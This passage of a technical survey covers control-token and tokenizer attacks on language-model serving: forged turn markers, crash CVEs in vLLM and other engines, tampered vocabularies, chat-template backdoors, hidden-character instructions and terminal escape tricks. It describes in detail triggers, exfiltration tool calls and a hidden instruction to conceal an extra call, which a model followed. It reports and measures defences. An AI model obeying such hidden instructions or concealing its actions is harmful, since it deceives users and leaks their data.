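Two results on Llama-3.1 conflict for reasons that remain unexplained. Zhan and colleagues' original block and Yang and colleagues' forged system attack both put the instruction in a forged system turn and then open a user turn. Removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' block from 98.2 to 39.7 percent, but raised that of Yang and colleagues' attack from 25.7 to 90.9 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that without the ids, the whole forged text stays inside the user's current message. With the ids, the instruction may look like part of a finished system turn, followed by a user turn with nothing to answer. That could explain Yang and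 colleagues' result, but Zhan and colleagues' block has the same structure and worked best with its ids intact.

Neither paper varied the task, the position of the attacker's text, and the system message separately on the same model, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Running both sets of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B in both positions would be a good start. Meanwhile, operators of open-weight models can measure the reserved id's effect in their own application by encoding the same test injections with and without it and comparing the success rates.

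## What can control tokens and altered tokenizer files do to a model server?

A forged turn boundary does harm only if the model acts on it. But the serving engine's own code also reads some control tokens, and a forged one can crash that code regardless of how the model was trained.

### A placeholder with no picture behind it

An image can't be written as text, so a chat with an image contains a placeholder token where the image belongs. *Question about InternVL implementation*, a thread on vLLM's forum, explains that the engine finds these placeholders and repeats each one to match the size of the attached image. Later code relies on every placeholder having a corresponding image or video.

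Text alone can break that link. GitHub's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) traces what happens in vLLM with Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images and video:

1. The attacker sends a chat message with no attachment. Its text contains the markers for an image or a video.
2. The tokenizer, at its default settings, converts the markers into reserved ids.
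3. vLLM works out a position for every token. A video's position has three parts (time, height and width), so the code counts the video placeholders and looks up the dimensions of that many videos in a list.
4. The list is empty because the request contains no video. The code doesn't check for this, and the lookup raises an error that nothing catches.

At best, the sender gets an internal server error. In some deployments, one request is enough to make the worker (the process that runs the model) exit, which reduces capacity until someone restarts it.

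The flaw is CVE-2026-44222 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It affects vLLM from version 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. Its severity score in the official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), is 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because it can cause a complete loss of availability but gives no access to data. The record also includes a May 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found no exploitation.

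The severity ratings are inconsistent. The advisory's text rates the flaw as high, as does Red Hat's *vLLM* (2026), a tracking entry for the same flaw. The text also describes the attack as unauthenticated, but the advisory's score is calculated for an attacker who has basic access. For an earlier vLLM flaw, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* lists a score of 6.5 from Red Hat and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, and the only difference in the inputs is whether the attacker needs an account. A public chatbot gives everyone that access, so its operator should probably use the higher score.

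### The same failure in other engines

The finders had already presented the problem in December 2025, at the security conference Black Hat Europe. Ding, Xu and colleagues, in *Token Injection*, showed text-only crashes in three engines:

| Engine | Model | Requests needed | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | Lookup in an empty list |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Qwen2.5-VL | 2 | The first request corrupts the engine's state, the second crashes the GPU worker |
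| Ollama | Gemma 3 | 1 | The program reads memory outside its bounds and dies |

The TensorRT-LLM case starts with a similar lookup of image dimensions. This engine processes a long prompt in chunks. The slides show it trying to move a request on to its next chunk after the request had already left that phase, and a GPU error follows. The abstract for the talk, *Token Injection* (Black Hat, 2025), names three more engines (SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI) and six hosted platforms, including Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. In some cases the whole engine crashed, and in others only the sender lost service.

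Memory errors sometimes let an attacker read or change data, and one engine often serves hundreds of users. Ding and colleagues therefore built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of odd inputs, and looked for a way to leak or manipulate other users' conversations. They found none, but their fuzzer did not use information about the engines' internals, so the result rules out easy attacks at most.

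They reported the flaws in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, they listed vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft as having fixed them, while SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI and Ollama had not responded. NVIDIA is on both lists, presumably because they reported its hosted platform and TensorRT-LLM separately. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta answered that users could only deny service to themselves, which is fair if the crash ends one request, but not if it takes down a shared engine.

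The speakers also looked at the protection built into Hugging Face's tokenizers, presumably `split_special_tokens`. They estimated that about 0% of open models turn it on, and noted that the engines leave it off by default.

### Was vLLM fixed before the talk?

The word "fixed" on the slides is hard to reconcile with the advisory. vLLM 0.11.1 was available by 20 November 2025, shortly before the talk, and is well inside the affected range. The first version outside the range, 0.20.0, came out in spring 2026.

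The discrepancy has several possible explanations. An early repair may have covered only one type of placeholder, since the request on the slides used a video placeholder and the one in the advisory used an image placeholder. "Fixed" may have meant that vLLM's developers had accepted a change but not yet released it. Or the advisory's range of affected versions may be too wide, since it reports a reproduction only on version 0.10.0. Neither document shows which explanation is correct, so an operator should treat every version before 0.20.0 as vulnerable.

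Upgrading may take some work. According to vLLM's release notes, version 0.20.0 also moves to PyTorch 2.11, a breaking change for the software environment, and makes CUDA 13 the default. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can block this route into the faulty code by keeping typed markers from becoming reserved ids.

### Requests that stall the server

Placeholders can also slow a server down. GitHub's *phi4mm* (2025) describes CVE-2025-46560, a flaw in vLLM's code for Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts images and audio. Each time the code expanded a placeholder into the right number of tokens, it copied the entire list of token ids. With $k$ placeholders in a list of $n$ ids, this takes roughly $k \times n$ copying steps. If an attacker fills a message with placeholders, $k$ grows along with $n$, so the work grows with $n^2$.

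The measurements in the advisory fit this. An input of size 100 took 0.002 seconds, 1,600 took 0.6 seconds, and 6,400 took 11.9 seconds. If the pattern continues, an input of 10,000 would take about half a minute. The recommended fix is to go through the list once and write the expanded version into a new list. The flaw affects versions 0.8.0 to 0.8.4, and MITRE's *vLLM phi4mm* (2025) lists 0.8.5 as the fixed version.

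CVE-2025-62426 lets a caller hold up a vLLM server without using control tokens. vLLM accepts extra settings for the chat template with each request. According to GitHub's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025), the server passed these settings on without checking them, so a caller could make the template step tokenize the text as well. Tokenization at that point blocks the loop that handles all incoming requests, so one very long message delays all the others.

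This flaw affects versions from 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62426* rates it moderate because the attacker needs access to the interface, the delay ends when the request does, and no data leaks.

### Changing what an id means

So far the attacker has controlled only the input text, and the tokenizer files have been genuine. An attacker who can change those files does not need special input.

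NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* shows this with the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model. The vocabulary is a readable file that pairs strings with ids. In the original, "deny" is 9772 and "allow" is 3499, and the sentence "deny all unauthorized users" becomes

$$101,\ 9772,\ 2035,\ 24641,\ 5198,\ 102,$$

where the first and last ids mark the start and end. NVIDIA's red team changed one number in the file, so that "deny" also maps to 3499. The model then receives the ids for "allow all unauthorized users", although the person at the keyboard typed the opposite. The model's weights are untouched, and row 3499 of the embedding matrix still means what it meant in training.

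The reverse also works. The model can correctly choose the id for "deny" and the altered tokenizer can print "allow". Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, applied this to agents, whose decoded output goes to other programs as well as to people. Each attack replaced the text of a single vocabulary entry in Microsoft's Phi-4:

- A piece found in every web address gained extra text that sent the request through the attacker's server.
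- A harmless shell command became one that deletes a file.
- The character that ends a list of tool calls gained a second tool call in front of it, which sent the server's secret keys to the attacker.

In the last case, the attacker's server replied with an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the model followed it. The method works with SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF files. It also survives fine-tuning, which normally does not change the vocabulary.

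Divyanshu demonstrates the attack but doesn't report success rates. One weakness of the attack is that the altered text appears wherever the model produces the altered token, including in ordinary replies. In the shell example, the substituted command appeared in the model's own report. So an attacker would want a token that is common in tool calls and rare elsewhere.

Tampering can also have less obvious aims. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a changed tokenizer can make the same text use two or three times as many tokens, which raises the bill and slows the service. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, Liu, Yu and colleagues added a token that does nothing in the model it ships with. When a developer uses a standard tool to transplant that model's tokenizer into another model, the tool reconstructs the token as a malicious feature.

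All of these attacks require a way to change the files. NVIDIA's examples are write access to the online repository or to the local folder where the library keeps its copy, a script that runs when a notebook starts, and a compromised container build. An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a popular model and wait for downloads.

### A template that runs the attacker's code

A chat template is usually a program in Jinja, a templating language with conditions, loops and string operations. If the engine runs it without restrictions, an attacker can use a malicious template to take over the machine. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes such a flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in the SGLang endpoint that ranks search results. After an operator loads the attacker's model file, the next request to that endpoint runs the attacker's code on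 the server.

The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10, far above the scores for the crashes. The maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, was preparing its notice in April 2026. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, version 0.5.11 fixes the flaw by running templates in a sandbox, which denies them access to the rest of the system. The Hacker News (2026) puts an earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python and another in vLLM, both since fixed, in the same class.

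### A template that waits for a phrase

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from writing something extra into the prompt, since writing the prompt is its job. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built a backdoor this way. Their attacker downloads a model in GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file, changes the template, and uploads the result under a new name. If $T$ is the original template, $m$ the conversation, $\tau$ a trigger phrase and $\pi$ the attacker's instruction, the altered template $T'$ produces

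$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau, \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can be hundreds of lines long. The instruction appears as system text before the operator's own. Without the trigger, the prompt is identical to the original, so ordinary testing doesn't detect the change.

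Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The triggers were phrases that users might type anyway, such as a request for a precise answer. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers to factual questions and to include the attacker's web address in answers to general questions. They also ran three of the models as agents on AgentDojo.

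| Test | Normal | Backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Attacker's address in the reply, visible | 0% | 90% |
| The same, hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| The same, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| AgentDojo attack succeeds, GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| AgentDojo attack succeeds, Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| AgentDojo attack succeeds, Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19.2% |

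On factual questions, neither the trigger phrase alone nor the altered template alone changed accuracy by more than 1.7 percentage points on average. Results for three models were nearly the same across four engines, as expected when each engine runs the same template.

The accuracy figures mostly measure how far each model complies with a system instruction to answer wrongly. Models tend to comply, but some do so far more than others. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 0.2 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell only from 90.0 to 67.6 percent. The experiment also shows that a downloaded file can deliver such an instruction without anyone noticing. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally. The trigger was wording found on any checkout form, so the user did not have to type it.

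### Why cleaning the input doesn't help

A filter on user input looks for hostile text, but the input in these attacks contains none. "Deny all unauthorized users" and a request for a precise answer are both legitimate instructions. The harm occurs later, when the template adds its hidden instruction or the tokenizer looks up the wrong id. Encoding each message separately stops forged markers, but it still uses the altered vocabulary. Tampering that affects decoding takes effect after the model has generated its output.

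Defences against prompt injection fail for the same reason. AgentDojo's method of marking off tool results had no measurable effect on the backdoor. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The files need checking, and operators can't leave that to the platforms. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

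An altered template is readable text, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares a downloaded template with the model provider's original line by line. They consider this impractical at scale, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons and the tool would flag every change. This matters less for a single operator, who can review a template once and afterwards check only that it hasn't changed. Scanning a template for suspicious patterns doesn't require the original, but an attacker can disguise the trigger by encoding it.

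The same comparison works for the vocabulary. NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer when the program runs as well as in storage, because an attacker may redirect the program to a different folder after the stored copy passes the check.

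## Do filters, logs and terminals read the same text as the model?

Checking one representation of data doesn't guarantee what a component that reads another representation will receive. NVIDIA's advice to check the tokenizer again at run time guards against this problem, which also affects ordinary messages. A filter searches characters, the model receives token ids, a log stores text decoded from those ids, and a person sees what the screen displays.

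A filter may approve a string $x$ that other code then processes before the tokenizer encodes it. If $g$ is that processing and $E$ is the encoder, the model receives $E(g(x))$. The filter's verdict on $x$ applies to $E(g(x))$ only if both steps preserve whatever the filter checked. Tokenizers can also cause a mismatch on their own. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) explains that a guard model, which classifies text before the main model receives it, can misjudge text that the main model understands if the two use different tokenizers.

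### Six kinds of character

Unicode normalisation doesn't remove suspicious characters. According to *TokSuite* (2025), of the usual forms, NFD and NFC only split or join accented letters, while NFKC also replaces compatibility characters with their standard equivalents. For example, NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so later steps can't recover which one the sender wrote.

None of these forms changes any of the characters in the table below. A byte-level tokenizer gives all of them ordinary ids, in the order in which the text stores them. What a person sees is less predictable:

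| Character | Ordinary screen | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace | Nothing, or a placeholder box | Cursor moves back one place, and the next character overwrites the last |
| Carriage return | A space or a line break | Cursor moves to the start of the line, and later text overwrites it |
| Escape | Nothing, or a placeholder box | Starts a command that can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen |
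| Zero-width characters | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Direction-changing characters | Nearby text appears in a different order | Some programs reorder the text, others don't |
| Tag characters | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Zero-width characters mostly control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) points out that they can be seen in a hex editor, which shows a file's raw bytes. Direction-changing characters are for text that mixes languages such as English and Arabic. Tag characters are an invisible copy of ASCII, the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation. Their legitimate use today is in emoji such as certain flags, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models.

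Invisible characters survive most of the processing that text goes through before it reaches a model. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) wanted to mark documents invisibly so that the owners could later find out whether someone had fine-tuned a model on them. (These are not the Li and colleagues who studied respelled requests.) They collected 130 control and format characters that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, then checked whether they survived in other software.

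| Software | Characters that survived, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Four websites (Reddit, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub), text copied from the page | 130 |
| A PDF file, text extracted by a program | 20 |
| The Pile's cleaning pipeline for training data | 123 |
| Five other cleaning pipelines | 130 |
| Tokenizer of t5-small | 124 |
| Nine other tokenizers | 130 |
| DeepSeek's and Mistral's chat pages, typed text | 130 |
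| ChatGPT's chat page, typed text | 32 |

PDF files are the main obstacle, and how many characters survive depends on the font and the viewer. Only two characters survived with another font, and none survived copying from Firefox's viewer.

In the source code of the Reddit page, all 130 characters were escaped, meaning they were written as codes made of printable characters. On LinkedIn, 105 of them were. A filter that searches the source for the characters themselves would miss the escaped ones, and a later step that decodes the page would restore them.

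Stripping control characters from untrusted text doesn't normally stop forged markers, but it would remove all of them with the unusual tokenizer that *Back to Bytes* (2025) describes. The tokenizer's only ids are the 256 byte values, so it has none to spare for structure and reuses old control characters as control tokens. For example, character 26, which once stood for an invalid character, opens a tool call. The tokenizer doesn't reuse characters 9 to 13, because ordinary text uses them as whitespace, so a filter can leave them in.

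### Text that only the model reads

Since 2024, security researchers have documented that several leading models follow instructions written in tag characters. Hiding instructions this way is known as ASCII smuggling. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes a benign use, in which a teacher hides text in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

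A tag character takes four bytes in UTF-8. The first two are the same for every tag character, so the last two identify the letter. Yeung shows that DeepSeek's tokenizer splits each tag character into three or four byte-level tokens, and argues that a model can work out the letter from the final ones. The tokenizer has no entry for the hidden word, but the pattern is regular enough for a model to learn.

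This creates a channel that a careful human reviewer can't inspect. For example, a user may read an agent's skill file, which is a document of instructions, before installing it. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* uses tag characters to hide extra instructions in such a file. Models can also write tag characters, as Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* notes, so a reply could contain data that its reader doesn't see.

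In 2025 the security company FireTail tested the technique on chat assistants. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" on the screen but contains more text when Gemini reads the event to its user. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack.

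Google declined to fix it because it considers this social engineering and therefore the user's responsibility, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. That argument is weak when the user can't see the text. FireTail later tested Gemini with a different set of invisible characters, variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of an emoji. In FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), the message looks like a single moon or smiley.

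In the most systematic test, *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), five models answered 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to reply with a different word. Graves wrote the instruction either in tag characters or in a binary code made of two zero-width characters. Some system prompts explained the encoding, some only mentioned that hidden characters were present, and some gave no hint. In half of the conditions, the models could run Python. The table shows how often the answer contained only the hidden word, averaged over all kinds of prompt with hidden text.

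| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

When the models could use Python, they typically wrote a short program that turned the hidden characters back into letters. So a tool may recover hidden text even if the tokenizer breaks it into pieces that a model can't interpret.

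The averages overstate the risk from an ordinary web page. When the prompt gave no hint, each model complied at most 1.1 percent of the time without Python and between 0 and 11 percent of the time with it. The high rates required a decoding hint in the system prompt, which a web page's author doesn't control. Graves argues that an attacker might control similar text elsewhere, such as the description of a tool the agent loads.

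The models also differed by provider. With Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every benign instruction in tag characters but only 48 to 68 percent of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may merge tag characters, which would make them harder for the model to read.

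It seems more likely that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach the model. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's tokenizer gave each of the 130 characters at least one token, so it doesn't ignore them. Unicode has 97 tag characters, and removing them from the 130 would leave 33, the number ChatGPT repeated when the text came in an uploaded file. The test can't show whether the missing characters disappeared before or after the model ran, but removal beforehand would also explain why GPT-5.2 failed on tag characters even with a decoder available.

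Claude's resistance in FireTail's test is consistent with the results of Graves, who got high rates from the Claude models only with hints. Both tests covered models that their makers have since replaced, so the rates don't apply to current models.

### Text that a terminal hides

Coding agents often run in a terminal, where the escape character gives an attacker more control than an invisible letter does. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested an attack on version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Claude Code didn't filter escape sequences, the commands that an escape character introduces, from tool descriptions or tool output.

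In the demonstration, a tool returned a few harmless sentences about the user's computers and one sentence saying that Windows machines must download Python packages from a particular server. An escape sequence turned that sentence white, so the user saw a gap in its place. The model still received the words and later recommended the server.

That trick makes the letters white but doesn't change the terminal's background, so the sentence would be legible on a dark background. Two other techniques work with any colours. A sequence can move the cursor up, so that a fake report of a clean security scan overwrites the malicious instruction, or it can clear the screen. Escape sequences can also make a link that displays one address and opens another.

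In all of these cases the user approves or ignores text that differs from what the model received. Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder before printing tool output, and publishes a wrapper for MCP applications that filters control characters. Replacing only the escape character stops the colour and cursor commands but leaves carriage returns and backspaces, which can also overwrite text on the same line.

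### Dropbox's tests of repeated characters

The best-known experiments with control characters in prompts are from the file-storage company Dropbox. In *Don't you (forget NLP)* (2023), Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 two questions with control characters between them. The model answered both questions when they were separated by one carriage return, but only the second when there were 350 or more.

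Adding 450 written-out backspaces, each a backslash followed by the letter b, made the model ignore the first question. Up to 4,000 real backspace characters, about as many as fit into the model's context, did not have this effect. A filter that strips control characters would have let the written-out backspaces through, because the backslash and the b are both printable.

They then tried written-out backspaces against a typical application prompt, with instructions for GPT-3.5 to answer only from the supplied text "Hello, this is a test." and otherwise to say that it didn't know. The instructions and text before the user's question came to 331 characters, so 331 backspaces should have erased them if the model had treated backspaces as deletions.

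With 331 backspaces in its input, GPT-3.5 still declined to name a 1982 film that the supplied text didn't mention, but with 587 it gave the answer, against its instructions. It took about 2,400 backspaces to get it to answer a question about the meaning of life. With about 3,800, the model began to answer questions that nobody had asked, such as one about a cubic polynomial. The GPT-4 version with a 32,000-token context showed similar effects, but only with more than 10,000 backspaces.

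Dropbox found a better explanation in October 2023. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) attributes the effect to repeated tokens, whatever characters they contain. An everyday noun repeated 16,000 times between two questions also made GPT-3.5 ignore the first question and then repeat one sentence until it reached its length limit. This doesn't explain the result with 4,000 real backspaces, which should also have been a long repetition. The service may have removed or altered them before the model ran, but the posts don't show whether it did.

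In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that a single repeated token could make ChatGPT models drop their conversational behaviour and reproduce passages of training data. OpenAI then began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times.

The filter missed some prompts that triggered the behaviour it was meant to stop. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood repeated a two-token string 2,048 times, and GPT-3.5 responded with text from a software manual, including more than 100 tokens that matched the original. Another two-token phrase, repeated 12,000 times, sometimes made GPT-4 recite part of the Book of Genesis. A space before a word can also affect whether it is a single token. In the tokenizer these models used, "accomplishment" is one token with a space in front and three without.

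Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that the models leaked training data, and by 29 January it was also blocking repeated strings of several tokens. In a related finding, an eight-token prompt asking GPT-4 to repeat a phrase forever kept the service busy until the request timed out after ten minutes. OpenAI didn't confirm this as a bug but added a time limit on its servers.

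Breitenbach and Wood report that the repeated-token attack also works on many popular open models. They tested no model newer than GPT-4, so the thresholds are of historical interest.

### How a later step can rebuild a marker

A filter that catches every forged marker in the text it receives can still let one through if another program changes the text afterwards. Suppose a toy model's marker for a new turn is `=TURN=`, and an attacker writes it with the full-width equals signs used in East Asian typography. The filter could miss this version, and a later program could then convert the signs to ordinary ones, producing the real marker.

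| Step | Text afterwards | Contains the marker? |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | `＝TURN＝` | No |
| Filter searches for the marker | `＝TURN＝` | No, so the message passes |
| NFKC normalisation | `=TURN=` | Yes |
| Tokenizer searches its added-token table | Reserved id | |

Other steps that run after the filter can also recreate a marker. If a zero-width character sits in the middle of the marker, the filter finds no match, and a later step that deletes invisible characters joins the two halves. Lowercasing and decoding escaped characters carry the same risk. Normalisation can also undo a filter's own changes. One of the filters that Yang and colleagues tested replaces the characters of a marker with full-width lookalikes, which NFKC would turn back into the original characters.

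The tokenizer may itself change the text, since Hugging Face's library matches some added tokens only after normalising it. Developers who filter the raw text can't rely on the result unless they know how the tokenizer treats each marker.

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this in real tokenizers. They generated 16,415 altered markers, of which 27.3 percent produced a reserved id by default and 5.1 percent did with `split_special_tokens` on. On Qwen3.8-27B, 18.3 percent still produced one with the option on.

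These rates probably reflect alterations that left a marker intact, rather than tokenizers repairing damaged markers. In the same test, filters that searched for the exact markers stopped all 16,415 strings. Unless the filters also normalised the text, every string that produced a reserved id must have contained an exact copy of a marker. The risk of a damaged marker being rebuilt is mainly in the application code between the filter and the tokenizer, which the test didn't include.

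### What a log leaves out

After an incident, an operator usually can't tell from a text log whether a marker in a message reached the model as a reserved id, because the reserved id and the ordinary tokens that spell the marker decode to the same characters. What appears in the log also depends on whether the program that writes it skips special tokens and whether the marker has the special flag.

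| What the model received | Log that keeps special tokens | Log that skips special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved id, special flag on | Marker | Nothing |
| Reserved id, special flag off | Marker | Marker |
| Ordinary tokens | Marker | Marker |

The combination in the last column is the most misleading because a forged end-of-turn marker that worked may leave no trace, while a harmless one that the tokenizer split is visible.

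Encoding the logged text again doesn't show whether a marker reached the model as a reserved id or as ordinary text, since the default settings produce the reserved id in either case. A recorded token count gives a hint, because a marker is one token as a reserved id and usually several as ordinary text. The only reliable record is the list of ids that the model received.

Tag characters in a log are invisible in most viewers, and an escape sequence in a log file acts on the terminal of anyone who prints the file. A viewer that displays these characters as codes avoids both problems.

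### When a control token comes back as text

A model can also produce a control token in the wrong place, and the surrounding software may then pass it back as something else. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, found this while running gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. The model solved 42 percent of them, although OpenAI had reported 62 percent. The cause lay in the serving engine, vLLM:

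1. At temperature 1.0, the model occasionally generated a control token where it didn't belong, for example the channel marker right after a tool's name.
2. vLLM translated the ids into a structured message with separate fields for the tool's name and its arguments. The text of the marker became part of the name.
3. The agent software found no tool with that name and returned an error.
4. For the next turn, the agent software sent the whole conversation back as text fields, because the chat interface is stateless and doesn't keep the original ids. vLLM encoded the name as ordinary text, so the marker that had been one reserved id was now several ordinary tokens.

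This process cannot restore a damaged turn once it is in the conversation. In one run, the model tried to read part of a file and received the error. It attributed the error to its own misuse of the tool, and its second attempt also failed. It then stopped trying to read the file and ran a search instead.

Gupta and colleagues noticed the fault through the server's cache. A server normally reuses its work on the earlier part of a conversation, so the share of input it finds in the cache should rise towards 100 percent as the conversation grows. In this case the share sometimes dropped to zero mid-run, which meant the text coming back no longer matched what the server had stored. Operators can monitor their own caches for similar drops.

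To keep damaged output out of the conversation, the server now reports an explicit error and the agent software requests a new response from the model. The success rate rose by more than 22 points, to 64.64 percent. That gain reflects the fix for the whole fault, including tool calls that arrived with no arguments, and the share due to re-encoding is unknown.

Re-encoding can change tokens in either direction, depending on the encoder. vLLM treats message content for gpt-oss as ordinary text, so a reserved id came back as ordinary tokens and the agent lost track of its task. An encoder at its default settings turns ordinary tokens that spell out a reserved token into the reserved id, as in Dong and Qin's Llama outputs, which is what an attacker wants. Passing the original ids from turn to turn prevents both changes.

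## How should untrusted text be cleaned and encoded?

An operator can keep forged control tokens out of user messages and tool results by filtering the text before tokenization, or by encoding it so that the tokenizer never produces a reserved id. Filters are easier to add to existing software, but they damage text that legitimately mentions control-token markers, such as documentation, bug reports and source code.

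### Six ways to handle a marker

| Option | What happens to a marker in untrusted text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The service returns an error | Harmless documents fail too |
| Delete | The marker disappears | The model can't tell that anything was there |
| Mask | A placeholder replaces it | The model can't quote it |
| Escape | Lookalike characters replace its characters | The text changes, and NFKC can change it back |
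| Library option | Ordinary tokens, if the special flag is on | Misses markers with the flag off |
| Content encoder | Ordinary tokens in every case | The program must know which text is untrusted |

A content encoder is a second copy of the tokenizer that has no way to produce reserved ids.

Rejection suits short fields such as dates or product codes, where a marker is never legitimate. With longer text, an attacker can easily exploit it. For example, anyone who can edit a shared document can add a marker that makes every request including the document fail.

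Deleting control markers from untrusted text stops forged control tokens. In tests on Mistral-7B, *Separator Injection Attack* (2025) found that a filter with a list of forbidden markers reduced its attack to the level of ordinary injection methods. But a filter that makes only one pass can create a marker. If the filter deletes the toy marker `=TURN=` from `=TU=TURN=RN=`, the remaining text is `=TURN=`. The filter therefore has to repeat its search until it finds no markers.

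Deletion, masking and escaping all need a complete list of markers, which differs between models. A list copied from text-only test conversations will lack the image placeholders, which can crash a server if they remain in the input.

Both audits found that the library option `split_special_tokens` misses many tool markers. To measure what an attacker gains from this, Zhan and colleagues used only markers that the option leaves intact to build a forged block that closes the real tool result and opens a fake one. Letting the markers keep their reserved ids raised the attack success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points on the four models tested. On every model, the fake tool result was still a weaker attack than a forged system turn, by 18 to 51 points.

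### What filters do to harmless text

Yang and colleagues measured the damage with 200 questions about text that contains markers. In each question, the user message included a block of text, such as a server log quoting a stored prompt, that contained two of the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the block with each marker replaced by a fixed word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models. Nameless tokenization is the content encoder Yang and colleagues propose.

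| Handling of markers | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Scores were low without any defence because a model copying a marker generates the reserved id, which ends its turn. Masking and escaping did best on redaction, probably because the filter had already removed the strings the model was supposed to hide. Even with the text intact, the models counted the markers correctly less than half the time.

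Yang and colleagues wrote these blocks for the test, so the scores don't show how often such text occurs in real traffic. The damage may never matter for a weather assistant, but a coding agent that works on chat software will encounter markers constantly. On the three routine language tasks, where the texts contain no markers, accuracy stayed between 88.6 and 89.1 percent with every option.

### Do filters stop more attacks?

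Deletion and masking do not consistently stop more attacks than a content encoder, even though they remove a marker's appearance as well as its reserved id. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the models that each attack applies to. The defensive system message adds an instruction to treat the user message as data.

| Attack | System message | No defence | Delete | Mask | Escape | Nameless |
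|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged user turn | Task only | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged user turn | Defensive | 69.9 | 42.5 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 43.4 |
| Forged system turn | Task only | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | Task only | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

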